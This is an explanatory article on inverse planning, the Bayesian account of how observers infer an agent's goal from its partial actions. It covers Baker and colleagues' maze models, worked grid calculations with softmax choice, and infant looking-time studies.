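# Inverse planning: how people infer goals from partial action sequences, and what this offers for predicting and evaluating AI behaviour

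## What is inverse planning, and where does the idea come from?

Inverse planning is a hypothesis about how people infer another person's goal. According to it, an observer has a rough model of how sensible agents choose their actions, and uses it to work out which goal would make the agent's actions so far sensible. The idea comes from cognitive science, where researchers have turned it into mathematical models and compared them with human judgments. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence use closely related methods.

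*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns, and starts running the other way. She may still be heading for her original destination and just moving erratically. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next thing.

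Her movements so far fit all of these explanations, but each leads us to expect something different. If she is erratic, she will probably turn round again. If she has changed her mind, her new destination is somewhere ahead of her, and her earlier path is almost no help in working out where. If she has posted a letter, the whole path makes sense as a route with two stops, and she has no reason to go back.

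### Running a plan backwards

Inverse planning means working backward from actions to the goal behind them. It reverses ordinary planning, in which someone who wants to post a letter, for example, works out where the nearest mailbox is and walks there. Baker and colleagues compare it with vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, reversing the process by which computer graphics calculates an image from a scene.

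The backward direction, from actions to goals, is much harder. An agent with a goal and a map usually has only one or a few good routes, but the same route can fit any number of goals. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, call action understanding "a fundamentally underdetermined problem" because emotions, desires, beliefs, obstacles and physical forces can combine in infinitely many ways to produce the same behaviour. For example, when a head chef sends a cook for two raw eggs, the errand fits a frittata and a soufflé equally well.

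Watching for longer helps, because the person will eventually either separate the eggs or not. But it never rules out every other goal, because a more elaborate goal can always fit the same path. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe give the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. Every step it takes is consistent with simply wanting the cheese, and also with wanting to reach the cheese by way of a particular spot that happens to lie on its path.

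So the observer has to make assumptions. One is that agents tend to pursue their goals efficiently. Without it, actions would not be evidence about goals, since the movements of an agent that moved at random would not depend on what it wanted. The observer also needs some idea of which goals are common. Many mice want cheese, but few are likely to care much about the exact spot they cross on the way to it. With these assumptions, the observer can judge some goals more likely than others, but cannot be certain.

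### The basic concepts

The *agent* is the one acting, which may be a person, an animated shape, a robot or an AI system. The *observer*, which may be a person or a program, watches the agent and infers its goal. A *goal* is a state of the world that the agent acts to bring about. The observer usually sees only a *partial action sequence*, the actions the agent has taken so far, before reaching its goal.

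To work out which actions are sensible, the theory uses a description of the agent's situation from decision theory, called a *Markov decision problem* (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, what each action leads to, and the reward or penalty it brings. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues use, the state consists of the positions of the walls, the objects and the agent. The agent can step to a neighbouring square or stay put. Either choice brings a penalty, which is slightly larger for a diagonal step than for a straight one. The penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the sensible plan is to take the shortest route around the walls.

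Golf can be described in the same way. The state includes the hole, the score and where the ball lies. An action is a choice of club and shot, and each shot adds one to the score. Here the outcomes are uncertain, especially for difficult shots, and a rational player picks the shots that keep the expected score low.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the best policy for a given goal. Real agents do not follow the best policy exactly, so inverse planning normally assumes a policy in which better actions are more probable but worse ones still sometimes happen.

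The inference itself uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It involves these quantities:

- The *prior* is the probability of a goal before the observer has seen any actions.
- The *likelihood* is the probability of the actions if the agent had that goal.
- The *posterior* is the probability of the goal after the observer has seen the actions.

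Most people out walking have no letter to post, so the woman's errand has a modest prior. But if she did have one, we would largely expect her to pause and then turn around, so the likelihood is high. A mailbox beside the spot where she paused would make the errand much more probable, while an empty stretch of pavement would make it less probable.

Erratic behaviour is a weak competing explanation because it can account for anything the woman does. Baker and colleagues point out that a model that assumes a very unreliable agent fits most paths moderately well and none of them closely. An observer who relies too much on this explanation learns very little about where she is going.

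### Shapes, chess computers and chickens

Long before anyone wrote down such a model, psychologists knew that people readily see goals in bare movement. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) photographed cardboard shapes frame by frame to make a film of about two and a half minutes. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduates and asked them to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost purely geometrical report, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others saw animate beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story.

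Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 people to treat the shapes as persons, then asked them about particular events. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 answered that it was seeking protection or wanted to get away from the fight. Heider and Simmel attributed this agreement mainly to timing, because the disc goes in while the two triangles are fighting. The same movement would hardly look like hiding if nothing else were happening.

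The instructions pushed the second group towards human motives, though the first group saw such motives without prompting. More importantly, the cardboard shapes had no goals, so viewers could not be right or wrong about them. Heider and Simmel deliberately set aside the question of correctness and studied which features of the film produce which interpretations. Their results are good evidence that people readily attribute goals and often agree about them, but not that people do so accurately.

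The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked why treating something as an agent with goals should be a good way to predict it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers a person playing chess against a computer. The player could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). Neither was practical for the best chess programs, even in 1971. The player could instead predict the move by working out which one would be best, given the rules and the aim of winning. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

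In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We first work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward where necessary. Dennett applies this method broadly, even to thermostats and lightning, and people still argue about whether such broad use is justified in the case of AI.

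Two of Dennett's observations are important for inverse planning. One is that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent lacked some information or cared about something else, and only later doubt that it is rational. Most of us would look for a mailbox before concluding that the woman in the street is erratic. The other is that beliefs and desires depend on each other. We would expect a mouse with a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese. If it heads for the cat instead, it may not have seen the cat, or it may have very strange desires, and we can't determine which from its movement alone.

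Dennett's method mostly works forwards, from beliefs and desires to a prediction, and it requires the observer to keep track of what the agent believes. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra came to think that a simpler version could do without beliefs. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) had credited one-year-olds with Dennett's stance, based on how the infants watched an animated shape approach its target. Three years later, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) argued that infants might be using the simpler version, the *teleological stance*.

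The teleological stance relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of the physical situation. A goal explains an action if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching that goal in that situation. For example, a small circle might jump over a rectangle and come to rest against a larger circle. The jump is a reasonable way to reach the larger circle because the rectangle is in the way. If the rectangle were removed, the same jump would waste effort, so the observer should expect the small circle to move in a straight line instead. This reasoning refers only to present and future states of the world, so the observer need not suppose that the circle thinks or wants anything.

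Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with the chicken that crossed the road. We can explain the crossing by an outcome that comes after it ("to get to the other side") or by a state of mind that comes before it ("it wanted to be on the other side"). Only the second explanation involves attributing a mind to the chicken, although the two sound interchangeable.

The scheme depends on efficiency, which *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, a 2003 article on the theory, describes as reaching a goal by the best means available. The most efficient path is not always the shortest. In *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely point out that the number of steps also counts, and that a long detour can be better than a short route through a gap so narrow that the agent has to squeeze. An observer who assumes efficiency can infer different kinds of missing information. If an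 agent jumps on its way to a visible target and a screen hides the ground beneath it, there is probably an obstacle behind the screen. If the surroundings are in view and the action is still under way, the observer can infer the goal from the partial sequence by asking what end state it would be an efficient route to, though the theory does not put this inference in mathematical form.

The stance fails when an agent acts on a false belief or pretends. If someone searches an empty cupboard for biscuits, the cupboard's actual contents don't justify the search. To make sense of it, an observer has to ask what would be efficient if the world were as the searcher believes it to be, which requires attributing a belief to the searcher. Csibra and Gergely think that adults usually skip this step unless they have reason to suspect that belief and reality differ. In their 1998 paper, they also concede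 that the evidence could not rule out that infants were attributing desires all along.

### The first Bayesian models

None of these accounts provides a way to determine how confident an observer should be. If an action must be the most justifiable one available, it is unclear what the observer should make of a path that is slightly too long, or whether three steps towards a door should count for as much as ten. In 2005, Baker and colleagues argued that a purely deductive system could not handle so much uncertainty, and that inferences about goals should be graded and grow stronger as the observer sees more of the behaviour. They kept the principle of rationality, made it probabilistic, and named the result "inverse planning", by analogy with inverse graphics.

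In the same year, Verma and Rao, two computer scientists who wanted machines to learn by imitation, proposed a similar framework. In *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, a program learned its way around a small maze and then observed a teacher. The teacher's route was noisy, included a detour, and stopped short of the target. The program inferred the most likely target and went there without the detour. To do this, it used its own learned model of the maze and of how to move through it in place of the teacher's. This is convenient but would probably lead to errors if the teacher moved very differently from the learner.

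In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) turned the three explanations of the woman's behaviour into rival models and compared each with people's ratings of unfinished paths. In the 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues added predictions of what an agent would do next and acknowledged their debt to the teleological stance. In their models, actions depend directly on the goal and the environment, and beliefs do not appear separately because the agent is assumed to see everything. They present this as a special case of a broader theory in which beliefs can be mistaken. Also in 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues extended the approach to several agents in *Help or Hinder*. There, one agent's goal may be to help another up a hill or to get in its way, which is closer to what Heider and Simmel's students thought they were watching.

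### Two engineering relatives

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the machine-learning task of inferring a reward function, a numerical measure of what an agent is trying to achieve, from the agent's behaviour. Like inverse planning, IRL assumes that the agent is rational. But Baker and colleagues observe that the goals people attribute to one another are typically much more structured than the reward functions of conventional IRL. These goals concern particular objects or other agents, and may include subgoals or preferred routes.

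*Goal recognition* is the task of identifying which of several candidate goals an agent is pursuing. It overlaps with what AI researchers call plan recognition. Classic programs used logic, while many later probabilistic programs needed a table of how people act for each goal, or enough data to estimate that table. An observer with a model of planning can instead work out how a person with each goal would act, even in a maze that nobody has run before.

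The mathematics can be nearly the same in all three, but the standard of success is different. An engineer wants to know the agent's actual goal, whereas a theory of human judgment has to match what observers conclude, including when they are wrong. If everyone on the street thinks the running woman is late for a bus, a good model of those onlookers should also rate that as the most likely explanation, even if she has actually just remembered that she left the oven on.

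## How does an observer get from a few actions to a probable goal?

An observer can infer a probable goal with a calculation short enough to do by hand. For each candidate goal, the observer works out how good each available move would be, and from that, how likely the agent would be to choose the move it actually took. Goals that make the agent's moves more likely become more probable relative to the others.

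Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid, where the first number counts squares east and the second counts squares north. It can move one square north, east, south or west, and each move costs 1. Its goal is either A, at (3,3), or B, at (3,0), and the observer initially considers them equally likely. The agent moves one square east, then one north. How probable is each goal now?

### From route lengths to probabilities

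The calculation begins with the *action value*, Q, which measures how good an action is for an agent with a particular goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that reads about a contestant on an obstacle course and infers which trophy she is after. The paper defines Q as minus the cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal that begins with that action. In the grid, B is three steps due east of the start, so a first move east has a Q of −3. A first move north has a Q of −5, because it takes one step and leaves the agent four steps from B. In this grid, a move away from B always adds two steps to the route, one for the move itself and one to make up the lost ground.

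Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, defines Q slightly differently, as the expected cost of reaching the goal if the agent keeps making occasional mistakes on the way. A computer finds this by repeatedly updating its cost estimates for every square until they stop changing. The shortest-path version gives somewhat different numbers, but a person can read them from the grid.

The next step turns these values into probabilities by *softmax choice*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that an agent in state s with goal g takes action a is

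P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / [sum of exp(β Q(s, a′, g)) over all available actions a′]

The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0, all actions are equally probable. When β is large, the agent almost always takes one of the best actions. An action that is one unit of utility better than another is exp(β) times as probable.

Only differences in Q matter, because anything that all the actions have in common cancels out. Moves that waste effort on the way to a goal count against that goal. Goal A is twice as far from the start as goal B, but the distance alone doesn't make it less probable.

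*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses costs instead of values and puts a minus sign in front of β. It calls β the temperature, while Ying and colleagues call it the inverse temperature, but β has the same role in both formulas. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies the same rule to the actions of AI agents, but there the values are unknown, so the researchers look for those that make the agents' recorded actions most probable.

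*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2021) points out that softmax choice allows only for slips on individual moves. This makes it a crude model of error, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead will make more systematic mistakes.

With a fixed goal, the probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions, each taken from the state the agent was in at the time. This product is the likelihood. Bayes' rule then multiplies it by the prior:

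P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, the observer divides each goal's result by the total for all the goals.

### Two steps on a grid

Let β be 1. For each possible first move, the table gives the length of the shortest route that begins with it (equal to −Q) and the resulting softmax probability.

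| First move | Route to A | Probability if the goal is A | Route to B | Probability if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 6 | 0.440 | 3 | 0.711 |
| North | 6 | 0.440 | 5 | 0.096 |
| South | 8 | 0.060 | 5 | 0.096 |
| West | 8 | 0.060 | 5 | 0.096 |

We can check the top row by adding up the weights of the four moves for each goal. For goal A, the two good moves have weight exp(−6) = 0.00248 each and the two bad ones have exp(−8) = 0.00034 each. These add up to 0.00563, and 0.00248 / 0.00563 = 0.440. For goal B, east has weight exp(−3) = 0.0498 and the other three moves have exp(−5) = 0.0067 each. These add up to 0.0700, and 0.0498 / 0.0700 = 0.711.

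The agent steps east. Since the priors are equal, they cancel:

P(B | east) = 0.711 / (0.711 + 0.440) = 0.62

P(A | east) = 0.440 / (0.711 + 0.440) = 0.38

A step east is perfectly efficient for both goals, but it is evidence for B because an agent going to B is more likely to take it. An agent going to A has two equally good first moves and takes each less than half the time, whereas an agent going to B has only one best first move, east, and takes it 71% of the time.

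The agent is now at (1,0) and steps north. For goal A, north and east are again equally good and south and west are wasteful, so north has probability 0.440. For goal B, which is now two steps to the east, north is one of three wasteful moves, with probability 0.096. Multiplying the two steps together gives:

Likelihood of A: 0.440 × 0.440 = 0.194

Likelihood of B: 0.711 × 0.096 = 0.068

P(A | east, north) = 0.194 / (0.194 + 0.068) = 0.74

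The first step favoured B by a factor of 1.6, but the second favours A by a factor of 4.6, which leaves A ahead by about 2.8 to 1.

The observer does not need to store the whole path to do this. It can use the probabilities after the first step, 0.38 and 0.62, as the prior for the second and get the same 0.74. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which deals with animations that make the characters' goals clear to viewers, uses this step-by-step method. Its program starts with equal probabilities for all hypotheses about what the characters want and updates them each time a character moves.

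The observer can also predict what the agent will do next. It works out the probability of each move under each goal and averages them, giving more weight to the more probable goal:

P(next action | actions so far) = sum over goals of P(next action | s, g) × P(g | actions so far)

The agent is now at (1,1), where its good moves are north and east if it is going to A, and east and south if it is going to B. The probability of a step north, averaged over the two goals, is 0.74 × 0.440 + 0.26 × 0.060 = 0.34. The same sum gives 0.44 for east, 0.16 for south and 0.06 for west. East is therefore the best guess, but the observer would learn nothing about the goal from that move, because it is equally probable under both goals. The observer would learn much more from a step north or south.

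The observer doesn't have to start with equal priors. Ying and colleagues assume that people tend to choose nearby goals, so they make each goal's prior inversely proportional to the cost of reaching it. In the grid, that would give B a prior of 2/3 and A a prior of 1/3. After the same two steps, the probability of A would be only 0.59, even though the moves provide the same strength of evidence as before.

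With more than two goals, the evidence can take a long time to build up. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a method of this kind on simulated agents that take nearly the shortest path to their destinations. The prior comes from the places each agent visited on other occasions. The method's top choice is right only 34.8% of the time halfway along the path, and 67.7% of the time after 90% of it. Early on, many destinations can share a route, and a move that is equally good for all of them doesn't help an observer tell which one the agent is heading for.

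### How much depends on the agent's competence

So far β has been 1. Here are the same two steps for other values:

| β | Probability of B after the step east | Probability of A after east, then north |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

At β = 3, an agent going to B would step north from (1,0) only about once in 400 times, while an agent going to A would do so half the time. One step north is therefore almost conclusive evidence for A. At β = 0.2, the agent is so erratic that the probabilities are 0.22 for B and 0.30 for A, and the observer learns almost nothing from the same step. The step is stronger evidence at higher β because the observer expects the agent to waste fewer steps.

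However reliable the agent is, the step east can't raise the probability of B above 2/3. A perfect agent going to B always starts east, and a perfect agent going to A does so half the time, so the evidence for B can't be stronger than 2 to 1. The evidence from the step north has no such limit, because a perfect agent going to B would never go north.

Assuming a high β is risky. If the agent was going to B but made a misstep, an observer who assumes β = 3 will be 99% sure of the wrong goal. An observer who assumes β = 1 will also favour the wrong goal, but a couple more steps toward B could easily correct the error.

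β means little without the scale of the costs, because the formula multiplies the two. If every move in the grid cost 3 instead of 1, β = 1 would produce the bottom row of the table. Comparing β across studies therefore requires checking what a step costs in each. Baker and colleagues try a range of values and keep the ones that best match people's judgments, so their β estimates how reliable onlookers think the agent is. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) instead sets β to 0.5 in advance, with a cost of 3 points per movement, and doesn't fit it to people's behaviour. Fixing β beforehand is a stricter test because it leaves less room to tune the model after the fact.

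### Agents that change their minds

The model in the grid example, which Baker and colleagues call *M1*, assumes that the agent has one goal and keeps it until it gets there. M1 can explain a detour only as a result of the agent being unreliable. Baker and colleagues add two models, one for each of the other explanations of the running woman's behaviour.

In *M2*, the agent's goal can change along the way. After each action, the agent picks its goal afresh with probability γ. In Baker's thesis, it may pick the same goal again, so with two equally likely goals and γ = 0.25, the goal changes after an average of only one action in eight. In 2007, Baker and colleagues had defined γ as the probability of switching to a different goal, and had numbered M2 and M3 the other way round.

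The only addition to the calculation comes between one step and the next, when the observer mixes its current probabilities with the ones it would have for a newly chosen goal:

Probability before the next step = (1 − γ) × probability after the last step + γ × probability of choosing that goal afresh

This makes the observer gradually forget. Suppose that the agent in the grid, again with β = 1, takes two steps north from (0,0) and then one step south. The steps north are strong evidence for A and the step south is strong evidence for B. The observer's final probability that the agent is now heading for A depends on γ:

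| γ | A after the two steps north | A after the step south |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

With γ = 0, M2 is the same as M1, so all three steps count in full, and the step south looks like a slip by an agent still going to A. With γ = 0.25, that step looks more like a change of mind.

Mixing limits how sure the observer can be before each new step. With two goals and γ = 0.25, each goal starts every step with a probability of at least 0.125, so the odds in favour of A can't exceed 7 to 1. The step south favours B by 7.4 to 1, so it would make B more probable than A however strong the earlier evidence for A had been.

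With M2, an observer who has seen the whole path can also conclude that the agent was going to A at the start and to B by the end, and later moves can help settle what an earlier, ambiguous move was for. M1 can't do this because it assigns one goal to the entire path.

At γ = 1, the agent picks a new goal before every action, so only the latest action is evidence of the current goal. Baker and colleagues call this limit *H*, for heuristic. It amounts to the rule that an agent is probably going wherever it has just moved towards, and they compare it with the full calculation. The rule and the other models often agree when an agent walks straight to its goal, but they differ when the latest step is ambiguous and the earlier ones were not.

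### Agents that stop on the way

The woman may have gone to post a letter before heading somewhere else. *M3* covers cases like this by allowing subgoals, places the agent means to pass through before it reaches its final goal. The prior probability of a subgoal is κ, and when κ = 0, M3 is again the same as M1. The general version allows any number of subgoals, but in their experiments Baker and colleagues allow at most one, which could be any square in the maze.

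The observer finds the likelihood by splitting the path at the stop. It scores the earlier steps by how well they lead to the stop, and the later steps by how well they lead to the final goal.

A long enough list of stops could fit any path, so the prior gives longer lists a lower probability. Suppose the observer already knows that the agent will end up at B, and sees it go east and then north as before. If the agent was going straight to B, the likelihood of these moves is 0.068. If it meant to stop at (1,1) first, the step east was one of two good moves and the step north was the only good one, so the likelihood is 0.440 × 0.711 = 0.313, which is 4.6 times as high.

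But the stop could have been on any square. If κ is 0.5 and the grid has 100 squares, this particular stop has a prior probability of only 0.005, against 0.5 for no stop, which makes it 100 times less probable. After the observer sees the detour, it is still about 22 times less probable, so the observer should attribute the detour to chance.

If the agent repeats the same trip, the evidence multiplies. After three trips the two explanations are about equally probable, and after a fourth the stop is more than four times as probable as the alternative. Baker and colleagues compare this to someone's walk home from work. One small detour probably has no purpose, but a person who leaves the direct route at the same spot every day is probably buying groceries there. A longer detour needs fewer repetitions, because an agent without a stop would have to make more mistakes in a row to produce it.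 The evidence is even stronger if the person sets out from a different place, such as a doctor's office, and still passes the shop.

M2 and M3 can both explain a path that goes to one place and then another, but they predict different things about the next trip. If the woman had a letter to post, she would visit the mailbox first wherever she started. If she changed her mind, there is no reason to expect her to go near it again.

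Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues redraw the three models as networks in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*. In M1, a single goal influences every action. In M2, each goal in a chain influences the next goal and the current action. M3 has a similar chain with an overall goal above it. They prove that a computer can find the most probable explanation efficiently in all three, although this is not true in general if an agent can pursue many goals at once.

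### The road not taken

The first step in the grid example showed that what an observer can infer from an action depends on what else the agent could have done. These alternatives matter much more when the agent passes up a shortcut.

In this example, a wall two squares east of the start runs from the southern edge of the grid up to (2,2). Both goals are on the far side, so the agent has to go round the wall's northern end, through (2,3). It takes three steps north, to (0,3), and the observer again assumes β = 1.

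If the wall is solid, these steps don't help the observer tell which goal the agent has. The agent has to walk round the top to reach either A or B, and at each step north is one of two equally good moves for either goal. The likelihood is 0.440 × 0.440 × 0.440 = 0.085 for both goals, so the probability of A stays at 0.50.

Adding a gap to the wall at (2,0), directly between the start and B, changes nothing for an agent going to A, because the route through the gap is no shorter than the route over the top. But an agent going to B should now walk straight through the gap, and every step north takes it further from B. The likelihood for B becomes 0.096 × 0.060 × 0.060 = 0.00034, while the likelihood for A is still 0.085. The probability of A rises to 0.996.

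The agent made the same three moves in both cases and never went near the gap. Baker and colleagues describe this as a counterfactual inference that the agent would have taken the shortcut if it had been going to B. Their mazes include pairs that differ only in whether the wall has a gap, to test whether people reason this way too.

The models differ in how long this evidence affects their estimates. If the agent's next step is east, along the top of the wall, M1 gives A a probability of 0.998 and M2, with γ = 0.25, gives it 0.91. H's estimate falls back to 0.62 because it no longer takes into account that the agent passed the gap. If the agent then rounds the wall and heads down towards B, M1 has to treat the whole route as a series of mistakes, while M2 can explain it as a change of goal along the way.

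An observer can also learn about an agent's goal when the agent passes up a chance to stop. In one scenario from Ying and colleagues, a contestant called Alice has a gold trophy 2 steps to her east, a silver one 3 steps to her south and a bronze one 5 steps to her south. She walks 4 steps south. Her first three steps take her to the silver trophy, and they fit silver and bronze equally well. Her fourth takes her past the silver, so she is most likely going for the bronze.

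This kind of inference depends on the observer knowing which options the agent had. If Alice didn't know that the silver trophy was there, an observer can't tell from her walking past it whether she wanted it. In a maze, the observer can list every move the agent could have made. In ordinary life the observer has to come up with the alternatives, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) identifies how observers do this as a central challenge for the theory. For example, a man who walks home in the rain may be avoiding the bus or saving the fare, but both explanations assume that he could have taken a bus.

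## Do people infer goals this way?

Adults' judgments about goals come close to what inverse planning predicts, at least in simple scenes with a short list of possible goals. It is much harder to establish whether people reach these judgments by anything like the calculation in the previous section.

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments in which Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with the predictions of four models. In M1 the agent has one fixed goal, in M2 the goal can change, and in M3 the agent may make stops on the way to its goal. The fourth model, H, is based on only the agent's latest move.

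### Aliens in a maze

In the first experiment, 16 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) subject pool watched animations of a small circle moving through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high. According to the cover story, each circle was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, A, B or C. Aliens could not pass through walls, but they could use gaps in them. The circle left a trail so that participants didn't have to remember its path. The animation paused before the circle reached its goal. Participants then picked the goal they thought most likely and rated how likely the other two were relative to it.

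A wall much like the one in the last grid example stood between the start and goals A and B, and in some mazes it had a gap. Baker and colleagues also varied the position of C, the alien's route and the moment of the pause, which gave 99 animations. They turned each person's ratings into probabilities that added to 1, then averaged them over the 16 people.

People were usually unsure at first and grew more confident as the alien moved. When the wall was solid, they rated A and B about equally likely until the alien got past it. When the wall had a gap and the alien went round the wall anyway, they thought B less likely while it was still on its way round. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

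The second experiment also had 16 participants. They watched a longer stretch of the path, then saw a red cross on an earlier point and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" there. An alien that ends up heading for B may have set out for A, and people's answers did vary along the path. M1 and M3 can't reproduce this variation because they give the same answer at every point.

In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien make four complete trips to a single visible goal. After each trip, they saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one passing through a square where the alien might have been stopping, and rated which it was more likely to take next. The task had eight versions, which varied whether the alien's trips were direct, whether a wall was in the way, and whether the possible stop was near the final goal or far from it.

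People inferred that the alien was making a stop when it kept going out of its way to pass through the same square. Each trip made them surer, as did a longer detour. When the path bent only because a wall was in the way, they expected the alien to go straight to its goal next time. This matches the earlier example of the walk home.

The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. Baker and colleagues fitted the models to part of the data and tested them on the rest, so that M2 and M3 would not score better just because they have an extra parameter.

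| What people judged | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Past goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

M1 fails in the last row because it always predicts the most direct route. M2 and H could not make predictions there without an extension. They treat each stop as a change of mind, so they predict more arbitrary changes of mind on the next trip.

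M2 fits people's ratings best in two experiments and M3 in one, which is a little awkward for the theory, because a good fit means less if researchers can choose a new model for each experiment. Baker and colleagues respond by calculating how well each model explains the aliens' movements, without using people's ratings. M2 explains the movements best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, so people may simply be working out what kind of goals these aliens have. That is plausible, but three experiments are not many to test it on.

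The best-fitting parameters also differed between experiments. In the first, M2 matched people best when the alien had a 25% chance of choosing its goal afresh after each step. In the second, it matched them best with a 65% chance and a less reliable alien. The instructions may have contributed, because the second group was told that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go.

### The near tie between M2 and H

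In the first experiment, M2 scored 0.97 and H scored 0.96. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.032) but very small, given that M2 does a full calculation and H uses only the latest move.

The main reason is that the two models made similar predictions for most of the animations. Baker and colleagues looked more closely at the 10th and 11th steps in the mazes with a gap, where the predictions differed.

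By the 10th step, the alien's latest moves fit A and B equally well, but if it went round the wall earlier and ignored the gap, that path fits A better. People who saw this path rated A nearly twice as likely as B. A is also more likely under M1, M2 and M3, while under H the two are about equally likely.

If the alien makes another ambiguous move at the 11th step, people still favour A, which H again fails to predict. If it moves clearly towards B, people switch to B. M2 and H also switch, M3 switches only weakly, and M1 still favours A. Only M2 matches people's judgments in every case.

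H's largest errors all occur in these trials, where a rule without a memory should go wrong. This makes the case against H stronger than the overall scores suggest, but the case still rests on a small number of animations and 16 people.

H is also less simple than it sounds, because it is a special case of M2 and uses the same action values, so it takes account of walls. Suppose B is behind a solid wall. A step along the wall can take the alien farther from B in a straight line and still count as a step towards B, because it shortens the walk. An observer who noticed only which way the alien was heading would misread that step.

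So the near tie suggests that remembering the earlier path made little difference in most of these mazes. All four models include some idea of a sensible route, so the tie isn't evidence that people can infer goals without one.

### What a high correlation can show

A correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds, because M1 scored 0.82 in the same experiment despite having no way to represent a change of mind. Any sensible model will do well when many of the answers are fairly obvious. The differences between models, and the particular trials on which they fail, are more informative than the best score.

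Correlation also doesn't measure some kinds of error. If people give three goals in different scenes probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a model gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation is 1 because the order and relative spacing match. But the model's lowest probability is much too low, and its highest is too high.

Averaging hides further differences. If half the participants are certain of A and the other half are certain of B, the average is 50% for each, just as it would be if everyone were undecided. A model that predicts 50% fits the average equally well in both cases, although in the first it describes nobody. Averaging also smooths out individual quirks, so a model usually correlates better with a group's average than with any one person's answers.

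Participants also had less to work out because they knew that the aliens were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, which places the aliens might be heading for. The results show how people weigh up a given list of goals, but not how they come up with the list or how often they are right.

### What infants expect

Adults might treat a maze as a puzzle and work out the answer deliberately. Infants are unlikely to do that, so studying them is a useful way to test how basic the assumption of efficiency is. Researchers usually measure how long infants look at an event, because infants are thought to look longer at things they did not expect.

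Gergely and colleagues used this method in a 1995 study, showing one-year-olds a shape that jumps over an obstacle to reach its target. As Liu and Spelke describe the design, infants watch the jump until they lose interest. The researchers then remove the obstacle and show them either the familiar jump or a straight path, which is new. Infants' looking times suggest that they expect the straight path. A comparison group sees the same jumps with the obstacle beyond the target, where it is not in the way.

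Liu and Spelke point out that infants could pass this test without any notion of cost. The infants might expect agents to go straight when nothing blocks them. Or they might learn during the experiment that this agent is efficient, or that its jumps are always just high enough to clear the barrier.

To test the first possibility, Liu and Spelke showed 20 six-month-olds a red ball jumping over barriers of various heights, and then showed it facing a much lower barrier. The ball made either a low jump, which the infants had never seen, or a high one, which they had seen but was now wasteful. Neither path was straight this time. The infants looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the low one for 11.4. A second experiment checked whether infants just like to watch higher or faster jumps. In a third, infants expected an efficient jump even from an agent that had been wasteful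 before, an expectation they could not have learned from its past behaviour.

Other studies point the same way:

- In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked longer when an agent took the costlier of two ways to the same goal (10.3 seconds against 8.1).
- Mascaro and Csibra (2022), in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, showed 32 infants of the same age two agents working together. The infants looked longer when the agents' combined effort was wasteful, even though each agent's own actions were efficient.
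- *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes a study in which infants of six to eight months watched someone reach for an object. They looked longer when the person moved other things out of the way unnecessarily than when the arm snaked around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

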